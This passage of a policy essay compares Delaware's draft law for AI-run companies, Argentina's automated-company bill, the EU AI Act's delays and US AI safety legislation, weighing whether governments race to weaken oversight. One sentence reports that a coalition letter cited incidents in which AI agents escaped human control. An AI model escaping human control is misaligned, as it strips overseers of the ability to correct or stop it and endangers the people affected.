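The draft would also extend Delaware law beyond the company's internal affairs. Delaware law would govern an AIC's contracts unless a contract provided otherwise. If an AIC managed stock for a warehouse in Ohio, a Delaware court would by default decide any dispute between them under Delaware law. An injured person in Ohio who had no contract with the AIC would be in a better position, because the draft applies Delaware law to injuries only where the usual choice-of-law rules allow it.

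### Who would pay for harm

A court can sometimes make the owner of an ordinary LLC pay the company's debts, for example if the company was only a front or was acting as the owner's agent. The draft would rule out both grounds as long as the AIC was "adequately capitalized" when the harm occurred.

To meet that standard, an AIC would need enough capital for its line of business and enough money to pay its debts on time. Its assets would also have to exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that Delaware's Secretary of State would set, and it would have to hold at least that amount in cash.

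Even the owner of a well-funded AIC would be liable for using it to commit fraud or a willful violation of law. The draft defines "willful" more broadly than the word suggests, including cases where the violator should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The owner would also be liable for letting the company do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. The draft also allows other laws to hold owners responsible for their own conduct, which might include carelessly choosing a faulty agent.

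Suppose an AIC has $1 million in assets and no debts, and the Secretary of State has set the minimum at $200,000. Its agent deletes a client's records, causing a $5 million loss. The company was well funded at the time and nobody committed fraud, so the owner seems protected and the client can recover at most $1 million.

But the draft also requires the owner to add money whenever the company needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and it lets creditors enforce that duty. The company now owes $5 million, so it needs more than $5.2 million in assets. Read literally, the duty requires the owner to put in another $4.2 million, so the liability shield protects the owner very little. A court might read the duty more narrowly, since the shield is meant to protect owners. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the main drafter, told the news site Spotlight Delaware that companies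 would join the trial to test an autonomous business with such protection. Legislators would need to settle the conflict between the duty and the shield before anyone could tell how well the law protects victims.

### Splitting a business into many companies

An owner can also limit what victims recover by dividing a business among many thinly funded companies, a practice much older than AI. In a case that reached New York's highest court in 1966, a taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A man hit by one of the cabs sued the owner personally. The court held that splitting up the business was not enough to make the owner liable.

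AI makes it cheaper to split a business into several companies. Ten companies with human managers need either ten managers or one who can handle all ten, but an owner can run ten copies of the same agent at little extra cost beyond the computing. If one AIC holds $1 million and causes a loss of $600,000, the victim can recover all of it, but if that $1 million is divided equally among ten AICs and one of them causes the same loss, the victim recovers only $100,000. Delaware's proposed annual tax is $1,000 per company, so the split would cost the owner an extra $9,000 a year in tax.

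Delaware's draft has some safeguards. An AIC could not own another AIC, and each new kind of business would need its own application. A court could also decide that $100,000 was too little capital for a business that might cause losses six times as large, and the liability shield would then no longer apply. But the draft does not stop one owner from having several AICs, or an AIC from owning an ordinary company that owns another AIC, so the committee that approves applications would have to notice these arrangements and refuse them.

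The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed that AI agents act through registered companies with human owners, called "algorithmic corporations" or A-corps. An agent's contracts and payments could then be traced to someone. Otherwise, when thousands of copies of a model are working for different people, a victim may not be able to tell which copy caused the harm or who was behind it.

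With an A-corp, the victim knows whom to sue but still gets nothing if the company has no assets and the law shields its owners from liability. Tracing works only if the owners are also easy to find. In Delaware's trial, the public certificate would name another Delaware company as the AIC's owner. The people behind that company would have to identify themselves to the state in the application, which the public would have no right to see.

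### Waivers and confidential records

The draft would let applicants request exemptions from state laws, regulations and licensing requirements. A committee would decide on the requests. Its ten voting members would include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, or their designees. The committee could grant only the exemptions an applicant requested, and the agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it.

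Under Delaware's draft, criminal and consumer protection laws would apply in full. The draft doesn't give labour and environmental laws the same protection, so the committee could waive a state rule on working hours if the agency in charge agreed. It could not waive federal rules such as the national minimum wage. Members of Delaware's AI committee told Spotlight Delaware they couldn't foresee which exemptions companies would want. Applicants may ask only to be excused from a form that requires a human signature, but the draft would allow much broader exemptions.

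Nobody could appeal to a court against the committee's decision to admit or reject a company, and the committee would not have to follow the state's usual procedures for making regulations. Courts would still hear claims for damages, and a creditor or the Attorney General could ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC that broke the law or ran short of capital. Appeals from that court go to the Supreme Court, whose Chief Justice might have helped to admit the company.

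The records that companies submitted would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn identifies this exemption as the main concern about transparency. The committee could share the records with other regulators and would have to publish a final report within six months of the last test. Until then, it could publish interim reports, but the draft does not require it to do so or to disclose which rules it had waived, so residents might not learn that Delaware had suspended a protection until the trial was over.

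### Fees and the threat of going offshore

Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said at a meeting in June that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues", Spotlight Delaware reported. The trial would bring in very little. Company taxes and fees contribute more than $2 billion a year, so Delaware would need 20,000 AICs paying $1,000 each to add 1 percent. The larger gain would come from a permanent type of company, which Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to create if the trial goes well.

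Officials also argue that AI-run business will happen whatever Delaware does. In the Fortune commentary *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) warn that without a lawful home in the United States, the activity will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. They prefer a company that has money, keeps records and can be sued. Nay has a business interest in the plan because he runs Norm Ai, which leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for industry.

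The commentary's point about anonymous software is fair, but an operator who wants to hide from the courts has little reason to apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General. The trial would mostly attract businesses willing to follow rules, and many of those could already operate through an ordinary LLC with a human owner. Delaware would learn something from watching them. But to show that the state needs to offer owners stronger protection, its officials would have to find businesses that would otherwise leave and that would accept supervision if they stayed, and the commentary gives no examples of these.

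Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the law. In April, the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some US state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's project, which was already under way.

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, is the most prominent critic in Washington. On October 26 he wrote to Meyer asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's role in the plan. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), Comer warned that the investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The law professor Andrew Baker called the liability shield too generous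 and poorly justified.

Quinn reported on November 19 that nobody had yet introduced the bill. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. Because it creates a tax, it will need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

### Argentina's bill

In May 2026, President Javier Milei sent Argentina's Senate a bill, prepared by deregulation minister Federico Sturzenegger, to replace the country's 1972 company law. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that existing law does not allow a company without people, since even a company owned by another company needs humans to represent it. The bill would have created "automated companies" that AI could run without human participation. It would also have recognised decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that run their affairs through software on a blockchain, a shared digital record.

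These provisions were part of a much broader bill, which would also move more company paperwork online and reduce the state's role in how companies organise themselves, according to Perfil's *El Senado debate la nueva ley que permitirá crear empresas sin humanos* (2026). Milei's government proposed to write AI-run companies into the general law, rather than run a temporary trial, as Delaware's officials want.

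The bill was openly pitched to foreign investors. Diario Panorama's *La sociedad automatizada es lo que Argentina necesita* (2026), an opinion piece supporting the bill, presents it as a way to make Argentina attractive for investment in the digital economy. Argentina does not rely on revenue from company registrations as Delaware does, so its government would be hoping for investment more than fees. But Argentina would gain very little if an AI-run company registered in Buenos Aires and kept its servers, customers and owners abroad.

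Sturzenegger defended the bill before a Senate committee in June. Critics there worried about liability, state supervision, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled. By August 11, the government's allies had revived the debate despite the criticism (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

Eight days later the government conceded the main point and agreed that companies run by AI would have to name a responsible person, as reported in iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) also attributes the changes to objections from the previous weeks. The bill was then still before the Senate.

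How much this protects people depends on what the responsible person has to do and how much money is available to compensate victims. If the law lets a company pay someone a small fee just to sign papers, a victim will know who the responsible person is but will probably get no compensation. If the person is liable for what the agent does, few people will take the job without controlling the agent or buying insurance, and the company will no longer be very autonomous.

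A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, is titled *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* ("Regime for Corporate Modernization, Agile Jurisdiction and Human Responsibility"). It also covers automated companies, but adds rules for identifying a company's real owners. It promises registration within 24 hours and a simplified form for foreign companies. Its sponsors evidently think a country can attract companies that can easily register elsewhere while still insisting on knowing who is behind them.

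### Blockchain companies, one-person companies and bans

US states have changed company law to accommodate software before. Vermont created a type of LLC for blockchain businesses in 2018. In 2021 Wyoming let decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) register as LLCs and allowed their founders to choose management by algorithm. Tennessee and Utah later passed their own DAO laws. These laws protected members from group debts they might otherwise have had to pay themselves.

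In a typical DAO, people vote on proposals and software carries out the result under fixed rules. An AI agent can change suppliers or email a stranger on its own, which makes its mistakes harder to foresee. Quinn notes that Delaware's proposal stands out because it specifically allows AI agents to be managers. Still, the DAO laws show that states, particularly small ones such as Wyoming, are willing to create new types of company for kinds of business that barely exist. The states may be competing for registrations, or one legislature may just have copied an idea it liked from another.

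Chinese cities are spending public money to attract AI businesses, much as American states do for data centres. Suzhou, Shenzhen and Shanghai have offered one-person companies benefits such as cheap office space and subsidised computing. In these companies, a single founder uses AI to do the work of a staff, so a human still runs the business. China's company law is also stricter with sole owners than Delaware's draft. In China, sole owners are liable for the company's debts if they cannot prove that its property is separate from their own, and the cities aren't offering to weaken this rule.

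Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 moved in the opposite direction by passing laws that deny legal personhood to AI. These laws would not necessarily stop a business like an AIC, because the company is the legal person and the AI only manages it. Utah has both a DAO law and a ban on AI personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by barring AI systems from serving as company managers, directors or officers.

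Even Ohio's bill would probably not stop a Delaware AIC from doing business with Ohio companies, because states generally recognise companies chartered elsewhere. To keep AICs out, Ohio would need a market-access rule, such as a requirement that every company operating in the state have a human manager or enough insurance. Such a rule would have the most effect in a large market like California.

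### Whether this is a race yet

Investors cannot yet respond to Delaware's law because it has not been enacted. No AIC exists, and Argentina has not yet offered an alternative. An online business could register cheaply in either place, but that alone does not show that owners would move for a stronger liability shield, especially one that comes with a capital requirement and a state committee. The number and type of applicants in Delaware's trial would be the first real evidence of whether they would.

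Governments are thinking about competition. Delaware's officials warn about business going offshore and also worry about losing charters to Texas and Nevada. But they have not cited a particular rival's law as the reason for their own. Argentina's government wanted to attract investment, and might have tried to do so even if Delaware had never published a draft.

Some of the proposed changes would add protections. Delaware's proposal would let officials waive rules and keep records secret, but it would also require AICs to hold capital and log their actions, which ordinary LLCs do not have to do. Argentina made its proposal stricter after criticism at home, without waiting for any other country to do the same. Argentina's revision is hard to reconcile with LoPucki's prediction that competition ends in no meaningful regulation, but a single change to a bill that had not passed is weak evidence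 against it.

These governments also show little sign of wanting common minimum standards. Delaware hopes to earn fees from a type of company that its rivals lack, and a federal law like the one Comer has threatened could remove that advantage. The draft does let Delaware's committee make agreements with other states and countries to admit companies approved by each other. These agreements could set such standards, but they could also let a company apply to the partner with the least scrutiny and then operate in all of them.

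## AI safety rules in the European Union and the United States

AI safety rules affect far more people than Delaware's draft, which would let a committee waive rules for a small number of AI-run companies. The EU has delayed or cut some of its rules but has also banned more uses of AI, and American policy became stricter during 2026. Politicians in Europe and the United States have warned that strict rules will drive AI business away, but if governments had acted on that fear, public oversight of AI should have weakened in both places.

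### What the EU delayed

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties were due to start in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets demanding rules for "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The maker of such software must check it for errors and bias, keep records and design it so that a person can supervise it. An AI agent like Luna would probably count as high-risk if it hired staff in Europe.

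In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final version, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new dates.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
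| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for some systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |
| Bans on AI that makes child abuse images, or intimate images of people without their consent | None | December 2, 2026 |

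Lawmakers gave mostly practical reasons for the delay. A company can show that it complies with the act by following official technical standards, but the bodies writing those standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published just one, on quality management. Without the others, a maker of hiring software has to guess how accurate its product must be to satisfy a regulator. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. In March 2026 the European Parliament backed a delay by 569 votes to 45, citing the lack of standards and guidance, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

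The regulation's preamble also mentions competitiveness, in a passage about companies that must follow both the AI Act and product safety law. This concern is separate from relocation, since a German machine maker with high compliance costs could lose sales to an American rival even if neither company moved.

### What the EU cut and what it added

The changes weakened some duties in addition to delaying deadlines. Since February 2025, companies had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. This duty was already in force when it was weakened, although the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* claims that the changes rolled back nothing already in force.

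The EU also narrowed its definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI inside a regulated product counts as high-risk. Software that stops lift doors from closing on someone would qualify, but software that only shortens the wait for a lift would not. Whether software qualifies depends on the purpose its maker gives it, so companies have some influence over which rules apply to them.

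A company that decides its system is exempt from the high-risk rules must still enter it in a public database, though with less detail than before. The Commission had wanted to drop this requirement, but Parliament and the member states kept it.

The two new bans, by contrast, tighten the rules. They cover "nudification" apps and general image generators whose makers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent such use. The EU's AI Office also gained power. It alone now oversees most AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and it can inspect and fine companies. This makes it harder for a large AI company to benefit from basing itself in a member state with a lenient regulator.

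Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". The changes may look cosmetic to a company that still has to comply in 2027, but a job applicant rejected by faulty software in the meantime has lost 16 months of protection.

### State laws and the attempts to override them

Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so states have written their own. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down. OpenAI warned that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models based on their size instead of how people used them. He also noted in his veto message that California was home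 to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation but cannot block a model.

New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $30 million to $3 million, though developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Hochul presented the result as a common benchmark for the country's leading technology states. New York weakened its bill to match a rival's, which could be called a race, but both states ended up with rules where neither had any before.

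In Washington, federal efforts focused mainly on stopping states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that criticised "excessive State regulation". Because an executive order cannot repeal state laws, it directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered burdensome. About a week later, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law.

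Members of Congress kept trying to preempt state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. In July it became the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and incident reports from the biggest developers. Its sponsors wanted uniform national rules in place of differing state ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

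A national rule can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Only a floor prevents a race to the bottom. In a September letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked the Senate for a floor. By December 4, three serious bills were pending, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

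All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, hold developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one of the three with a formal Republican backer. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

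### The federal government's change of direction

In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats the order as a break with earlier policy. But the review was voluntary, and the order gave officials no power to stop a release (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

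A second order followed on September 29, along with an accord between the government and leading AI companies. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with the companies to regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). In December, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord is not binding, so a company could drop out if safety became expensive.

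These events don't fit a simple race to the bottom. AI was worth far more in 2026 than in 2024, so governments had more to lose by driving it away, yet federal policy became less permissive. The coalition's letter suggests a reason, citing several whistleblowers and a wave of incidents that summer in which AI agents had escaped human control. Events like these make voters value oversight more. In the example of East and West, a race would likewise have stopped if residents had lost 7 points instead of 4.

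### How companies and regulators respond to each other

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game with a local and a global level. At the local level, a government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, companies choose whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the government either enforces the rule more strictly or tolerates the evasion. Companies may leave the market if enforcement is strict.

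Suppose a chatbot company earns €50 million a year in a country, and a new rule would cost it €20 million a year to follow. If it ignores the rule, it faces a 30 percent chance of a €40 million fine, which is €12 million on average, so it evades. If the government then hires more inspectors and the chance of a fine rises to 60 percent, evasion costs €24 million on average and the company complies. The company would leave if complying and evading each cost more than €50 million. The local game can end in no regulation, full compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

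At the global level, governments compete for AI entrepreneurs and investment, and companies can play them off against one another. Lancieri and colleagues see four possible results:

- Many countries keep their own rules and put up with some evasion.
- Countries agree on common rules, usually because companies and governments both find the differences too costly.
- One large jurisdiction's strict rules become the standard everywhere.
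- Rules diverge so much that companies have to build separate products or abandon some countries.

A race to the bottom can occur within this game when companies capture regulators, who then serve the companies' interests. Lancieri and colleagues, who set out the model in *AI regulation* (2025), say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator and that the French AI developer Mistral partly succeeded in doing the same in the EU. They add that governments face a tradeoff, because companies can exploit small differences between their rules, but governments that close these gaps by insisting on their own rules at home split the market.

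Lancieri and colleagues expected countries to insist on their own rules in areas such as computing and data and to cooperate only occasionally, which still looks reasonable. They also read Trump's decision in January 2025 to scrap several of President Biden's safety measures as an invitation to companies to move to the United States. That reading now looks less convincing, because Congress is considering bills that are stricter in some respects than anything in Europe.

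### When one market's rules spread

The law professor Anu Bradford, who coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012, set out five conditions for one jurisdiction's rules to spread to others, as California's exhaust limits did. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules, and the will to make them strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow the strict rule everywhere than to make separate versions of their products.

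AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a leading model is so expensive that a company will not want to train a second one for Europe, so a European rule about training could affect users everywhere. But the company can switch off a feature for European users at almost no cost, so a European rule about that feature may lead the company to withhold it in Europe instead of changing it for everyone.

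Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta have delayed or avoided launching their latest AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. In 2024 Apple held back its iPhone AI features there, and Meta withheld from European users a model that could interpret images. But both companies mainly blamed competition or privacy law, since most of the AI Act did not yet apply. Apple brought its features to European iPhones in 2025. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator, then returned with clearer privacy notices and an age check.

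A factory that moves abroad can still sell its goods to the country it left, but a company that withholds a product from a market loses its sales there. Its threat to withhold the product is therefore less believable in a large market. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then retracted the statement within days. A small country with an equally strict law would have less reason to expect the company to stay.

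### Competition for firms, rivalry with China, lobbying or bad drafting

Bad drafting best explains the longest European delays. The standards were missing, and if the EU had mainly feared losing AI developers, it would have relaxed its duties on general-purpose models, which affect developers most. It kept those duties and instead delayed rules for employers, banks and schools, few of which could leave Europe. Missing standards do not explain why lawmakers also weakened the duty to train staff, a change they attributed to the burden on smaller companies.

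Lobbying probably affected the timing. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the act. The Commission refused at once, then proposed a delay four months later. The deadline for standards passed in between, so the lobbying and the deadline may both have contributed to the change.

When officials in the United States argue against AI safety rules, they cite competition with China more often than the risk of companies leaving. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that safety rules slow a country down and that falling behind a rival is more dangerous than unsafe AI. This can produce the same prisoner's dilemma as a race for capital, with each country cutting oversight for fear of the other. But it can happen without any company moving,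 and minimum standards shared by California and Texas would not help, because the competitor is China.

Abiri answers that a lead in AI does not last. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, so a country that gives up safety for speed gets only a brief advantage. But the narrow gap could also support the opposite conclusion, because a month's delay matters more to a country that is only a few months ahead. Abiri also claims that investment flows towards regulated markets, but this is weak evidence that rules attract investment, since large, rich markets tend to have more of both. A better reason to doubt the argument for giving up safety is that China itself strictly controls training data and foreign AI systems, so it is hardly undercutting the United States by leaving AI unregulated.

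Companies and their supporters use both arguments. According to The Texas Tribune (2026), a congressional candidate backed by an AI-funded group promised to cut regulations to keep American AI ahead of China's and, separately, to keep cryptocurrency entrepreneurs "here at home".

### AI money in elections

By July 2026, AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, had put $43.3 million into that year's congressional races, WYSU (2026) reports. The Texas Tribune found that most of their advertisements do not mention AI. The spending does not always lead to weaker rules. Leading the Future, one of these groups, made Alex Bores, a supporter of AI safety rules in New York, its top target. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that Bores narrowly lost the primary to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety bill.

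Delaware's race for attorney general is more puzzling. The office matters to AI companies because it oversees companies chartered in Delaware and, under the state's draft law, would have a seat on the committee that admits AI-run ones. Baker (2026) reports in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* that a group called the Statehouse Fund spent $500,000 in August supporting the incumbent, Kathleen Jennings, in the Democratic primary. Jennings's own campaign had spent or still held about $475,000. Her main challenger, Dwayne Bensing, who wanted closer scrutiny of companies, had about $125,000.

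The fund says its purpose is to promote AI regulation, but its advertisements were about Jennings's lawsuits against the Trump administration. It got $525,000 from Public First Action, to which Anthropic had given $40 million since February. Anthropic says nobody may use its donations to influence the election of a candidate. Bensing accused Jennings of "cozying up" to companies she should be regulating. Jennings's campaign manager replied that the fund probably liked her support for limits on AI, and cited her role in OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, which she and California's attorney general approved.

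This shows that AI money can reach the officials who will oversee AI companies, but not that it weakened any rule. AI companies also do not always lobby for less regulation. Baker cites a Politico report that Anthropic pushes states for tougher rules while OpenAI wants the same rules in every state. A company may favour regulation because it believes in it, already meets the standard, or wants to help write the rules. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. A company's general support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of how strict a law it will accept.

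None of this lobbying depended on a threat to leave. A common minimum standard would not stop it, because companies would lobby over that standard instead.

### Is there a race over AI safety?

AI companies respond to rules mostly by changing when and where they launch products, and there is little sign that they move their offices or laboratories to escape safety law. OpenAI still had its headquarters in California a year after SB 53 passed. It would gain little by leaving, because SB 53 applies regardless of where a developer is based, and the RAISE Act covers models used in New York wherever they were built. The AI Act also sets conditions for access to the European market, so an AI-run business with a Delaware charter would have to follow it when it hired people in Europe.

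Governments watch their rivals, but they have responded by both weakening and strengthening their rules. New York copied California, and officials in Brussels and Washington both talk about competitiveness. The EU delayed protections for job applicants and borrowers but also added bans and strengthened its enforcement. California and New York passed weaker laws than they first considered, but these were stronger than what they had before. The clearest downward pressure came from the federal government's attempts to override state laws, which would have been unnecessary if the states were already racing to weaken them.

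Support for a common minimum standard is stronger for AI safety rules than for charters. The EU's AI Act already sets one for 27 countries, none of which can offer AI companies a weaker version. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Their request fits a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to the others. But the governments of the United States and China have not agreed to any such limit.

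## How easily AI-run enterprises could move, compared with earlier firms

The seven cases differ in what a company had to move to escape a tax or a rule. A company could change its charter just by filing papers, but it had to send its work to another country to escape a limit on airborne lead.

| Case | What moved | How easily | Who lost protection | The four tests | What slowed the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
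| Company charters | Legal registration | Very easily, though few large companies left Delaware | Outside shareholders, mainly since 2025 | States respond to rivals, lately by weakening rules, but few want a floor | Investors, federal securities law |
| Corporate tax | Reported profit | Easily | People who rely on public services | Probably met all four until about 2020 | The need for revenue, then the global minimum tax |
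| Polluting industry | Some factories, and used car batteries | Slowly, except for batteries | Families near Mexican lead recyclers | Some production moved, but governments rarely weakened their rules | Cleaner technology, national limits |
| Labour and welfare | Some export factories, very few welfare claimants | Fairly easily for clothing, hardly at all for claimants | Workers in export zones, welfare applicants | Governments probably followed cuts, mostly in enforcement; uneven support for a floor | National and EU minimum standards |
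| Data centres | Plans for new buildings | Only between places with power and land | Taxpayers and, to a lesser degree, neighbours | States outbid one another until 2026, but some stopped without a floor | Voters, lost revenue |
| Laws for AI-run companies | Nothing yet | Unknown | Nobody yet | Too early to judge | Critics at home and in Congress |
| AI safety rules | Product launches, not offices | Easily for one feature, rarely for a whole product | Job applicants and borrowers in the EU | Governments both weakened and strengthened rules | Market-access rules, AI incidents |

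Companies moved on paper far more readily than they moved their physical operations. Moves on paper mostly hurt shareholders and taxpayers. Workers and neighbours were less affected because they rely on rules that apply to a workplace, and most workplaces stayed where they were. Rules about what a company sells also held up better than rules about how it produces, because a company cannot escape rules on what it sells without giving up customers.

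When an earlier firm moved its charter or its profit, its managers, staff and machines usually stayed behind, subject to local law. An AI-run enterprise could also move its managers and some of its workers, because they are software.

### The jurisdictional choice argument

Inference Magazine's article suggests that AI could make office work easier to relocate, as the shipping container did for manufacturing. Once agents replace the staff who tie a company to a place, the work can "hop between datacentres", and companies will choose a location mainly for its computing capacity, light regulation and cheap electricity. The article adds that even laboratory work might become easier to move, since an AI could coach an untrained worker through a headset, though specialised equipment would still tie science to existing laboratories.

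This is convincing about labour, but a company has other parts too. For example, an AI-run enterprise might keep the books of small shops in Germany, with a German charter, a human owner in Munich, and an agent running on rented servers in Frankfurt. Germany then raises its taxes, and the owner thinks about leaving.

### The charter and the owner

The owner can easily move the charter by setting up a company in another country and transferring the contracts to it, with no other shareholders to persuade. But Germany may still tax the company, because it also taxes companies whose top management is there. If an agent runs the company, its top management could be where the servers are or where the owner gives instructions. If courts decided that it was where the servers are, the company could change its tax residence much more easily.

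The owner is harder to move. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) cites research finding that only 2.4 percent of American millionaires move to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the population, although several states have no income tax. Family and business ties keep them where they are. Rich people do move when moving disrupts their lives less. In 2021 the Norwegian municipality of Bø cut its wealth tax from 0.85 to 0.35 percent, and people moving in accounted for about 79 percent of the resulting growth in taxable wealth.

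Some of Norway's richest people have left the country. Its wealth tax revenue still rose from 27 billion kroner in 2022 to a projected 34 billion in 2025, according to *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026), because most taxpayers stayed and their assets gained value.

An enterprise without a human owner would have no such ties. Argentina's bill made human shareholders optional, though The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) reports that the bill still required a human to answer for the company's debts.

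### The model and the computing

The bookkeeping agent depends on a language model, and the owner may not control where that model is available. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI providers offer, notes that OpenAI limits free access to a list of supported countries. If a provider cut off a country entirely, an AI-run enterprise there would lose the model that manages it. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, removes that risk because the owner can copy it to any server with suitable chips.

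A small enterprise may also be able to move its agent to servers in another region just by changing a setting, because several providers let customers choose where a model runs. The choice can be narrow, however, as with Anthropic's setting, which offers only the United States or the whole world.

Thousands of enterprises could not all move their computing at once, because the destination would already need enough chips and power for them. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance and China had 15 percent, according to the research group Epoch AI. If every AI-run enterprise in the United States tried to move its computing to Ireland, most would find no free chips. When one customer leaves a full data centre, another takes its place, so the host country keeps the data centre and the tax on it.

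New capacity takes years to build. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. They also calculate how setbacks would affect the lifetime value of a 100-megawatt American data centre, worth roughly $10 billion.

| Setback | Loss in value |
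|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Losing typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| A moderate tariff on servers | $172 million |

On these figures, the tax breaks are worth about as much as opening seven months sooner. Inference Magazine's list of what will attract companies therefore omits the most important factor, how soon a site can get power. The ranking is more reliable than the amounts because Phillips-Robins and colleagues had to rely mostly on public data.

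American export controls narrow the choice further, especially for China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, which uses Chinese chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But Epoch AI also cites an estimate that more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite the controls.

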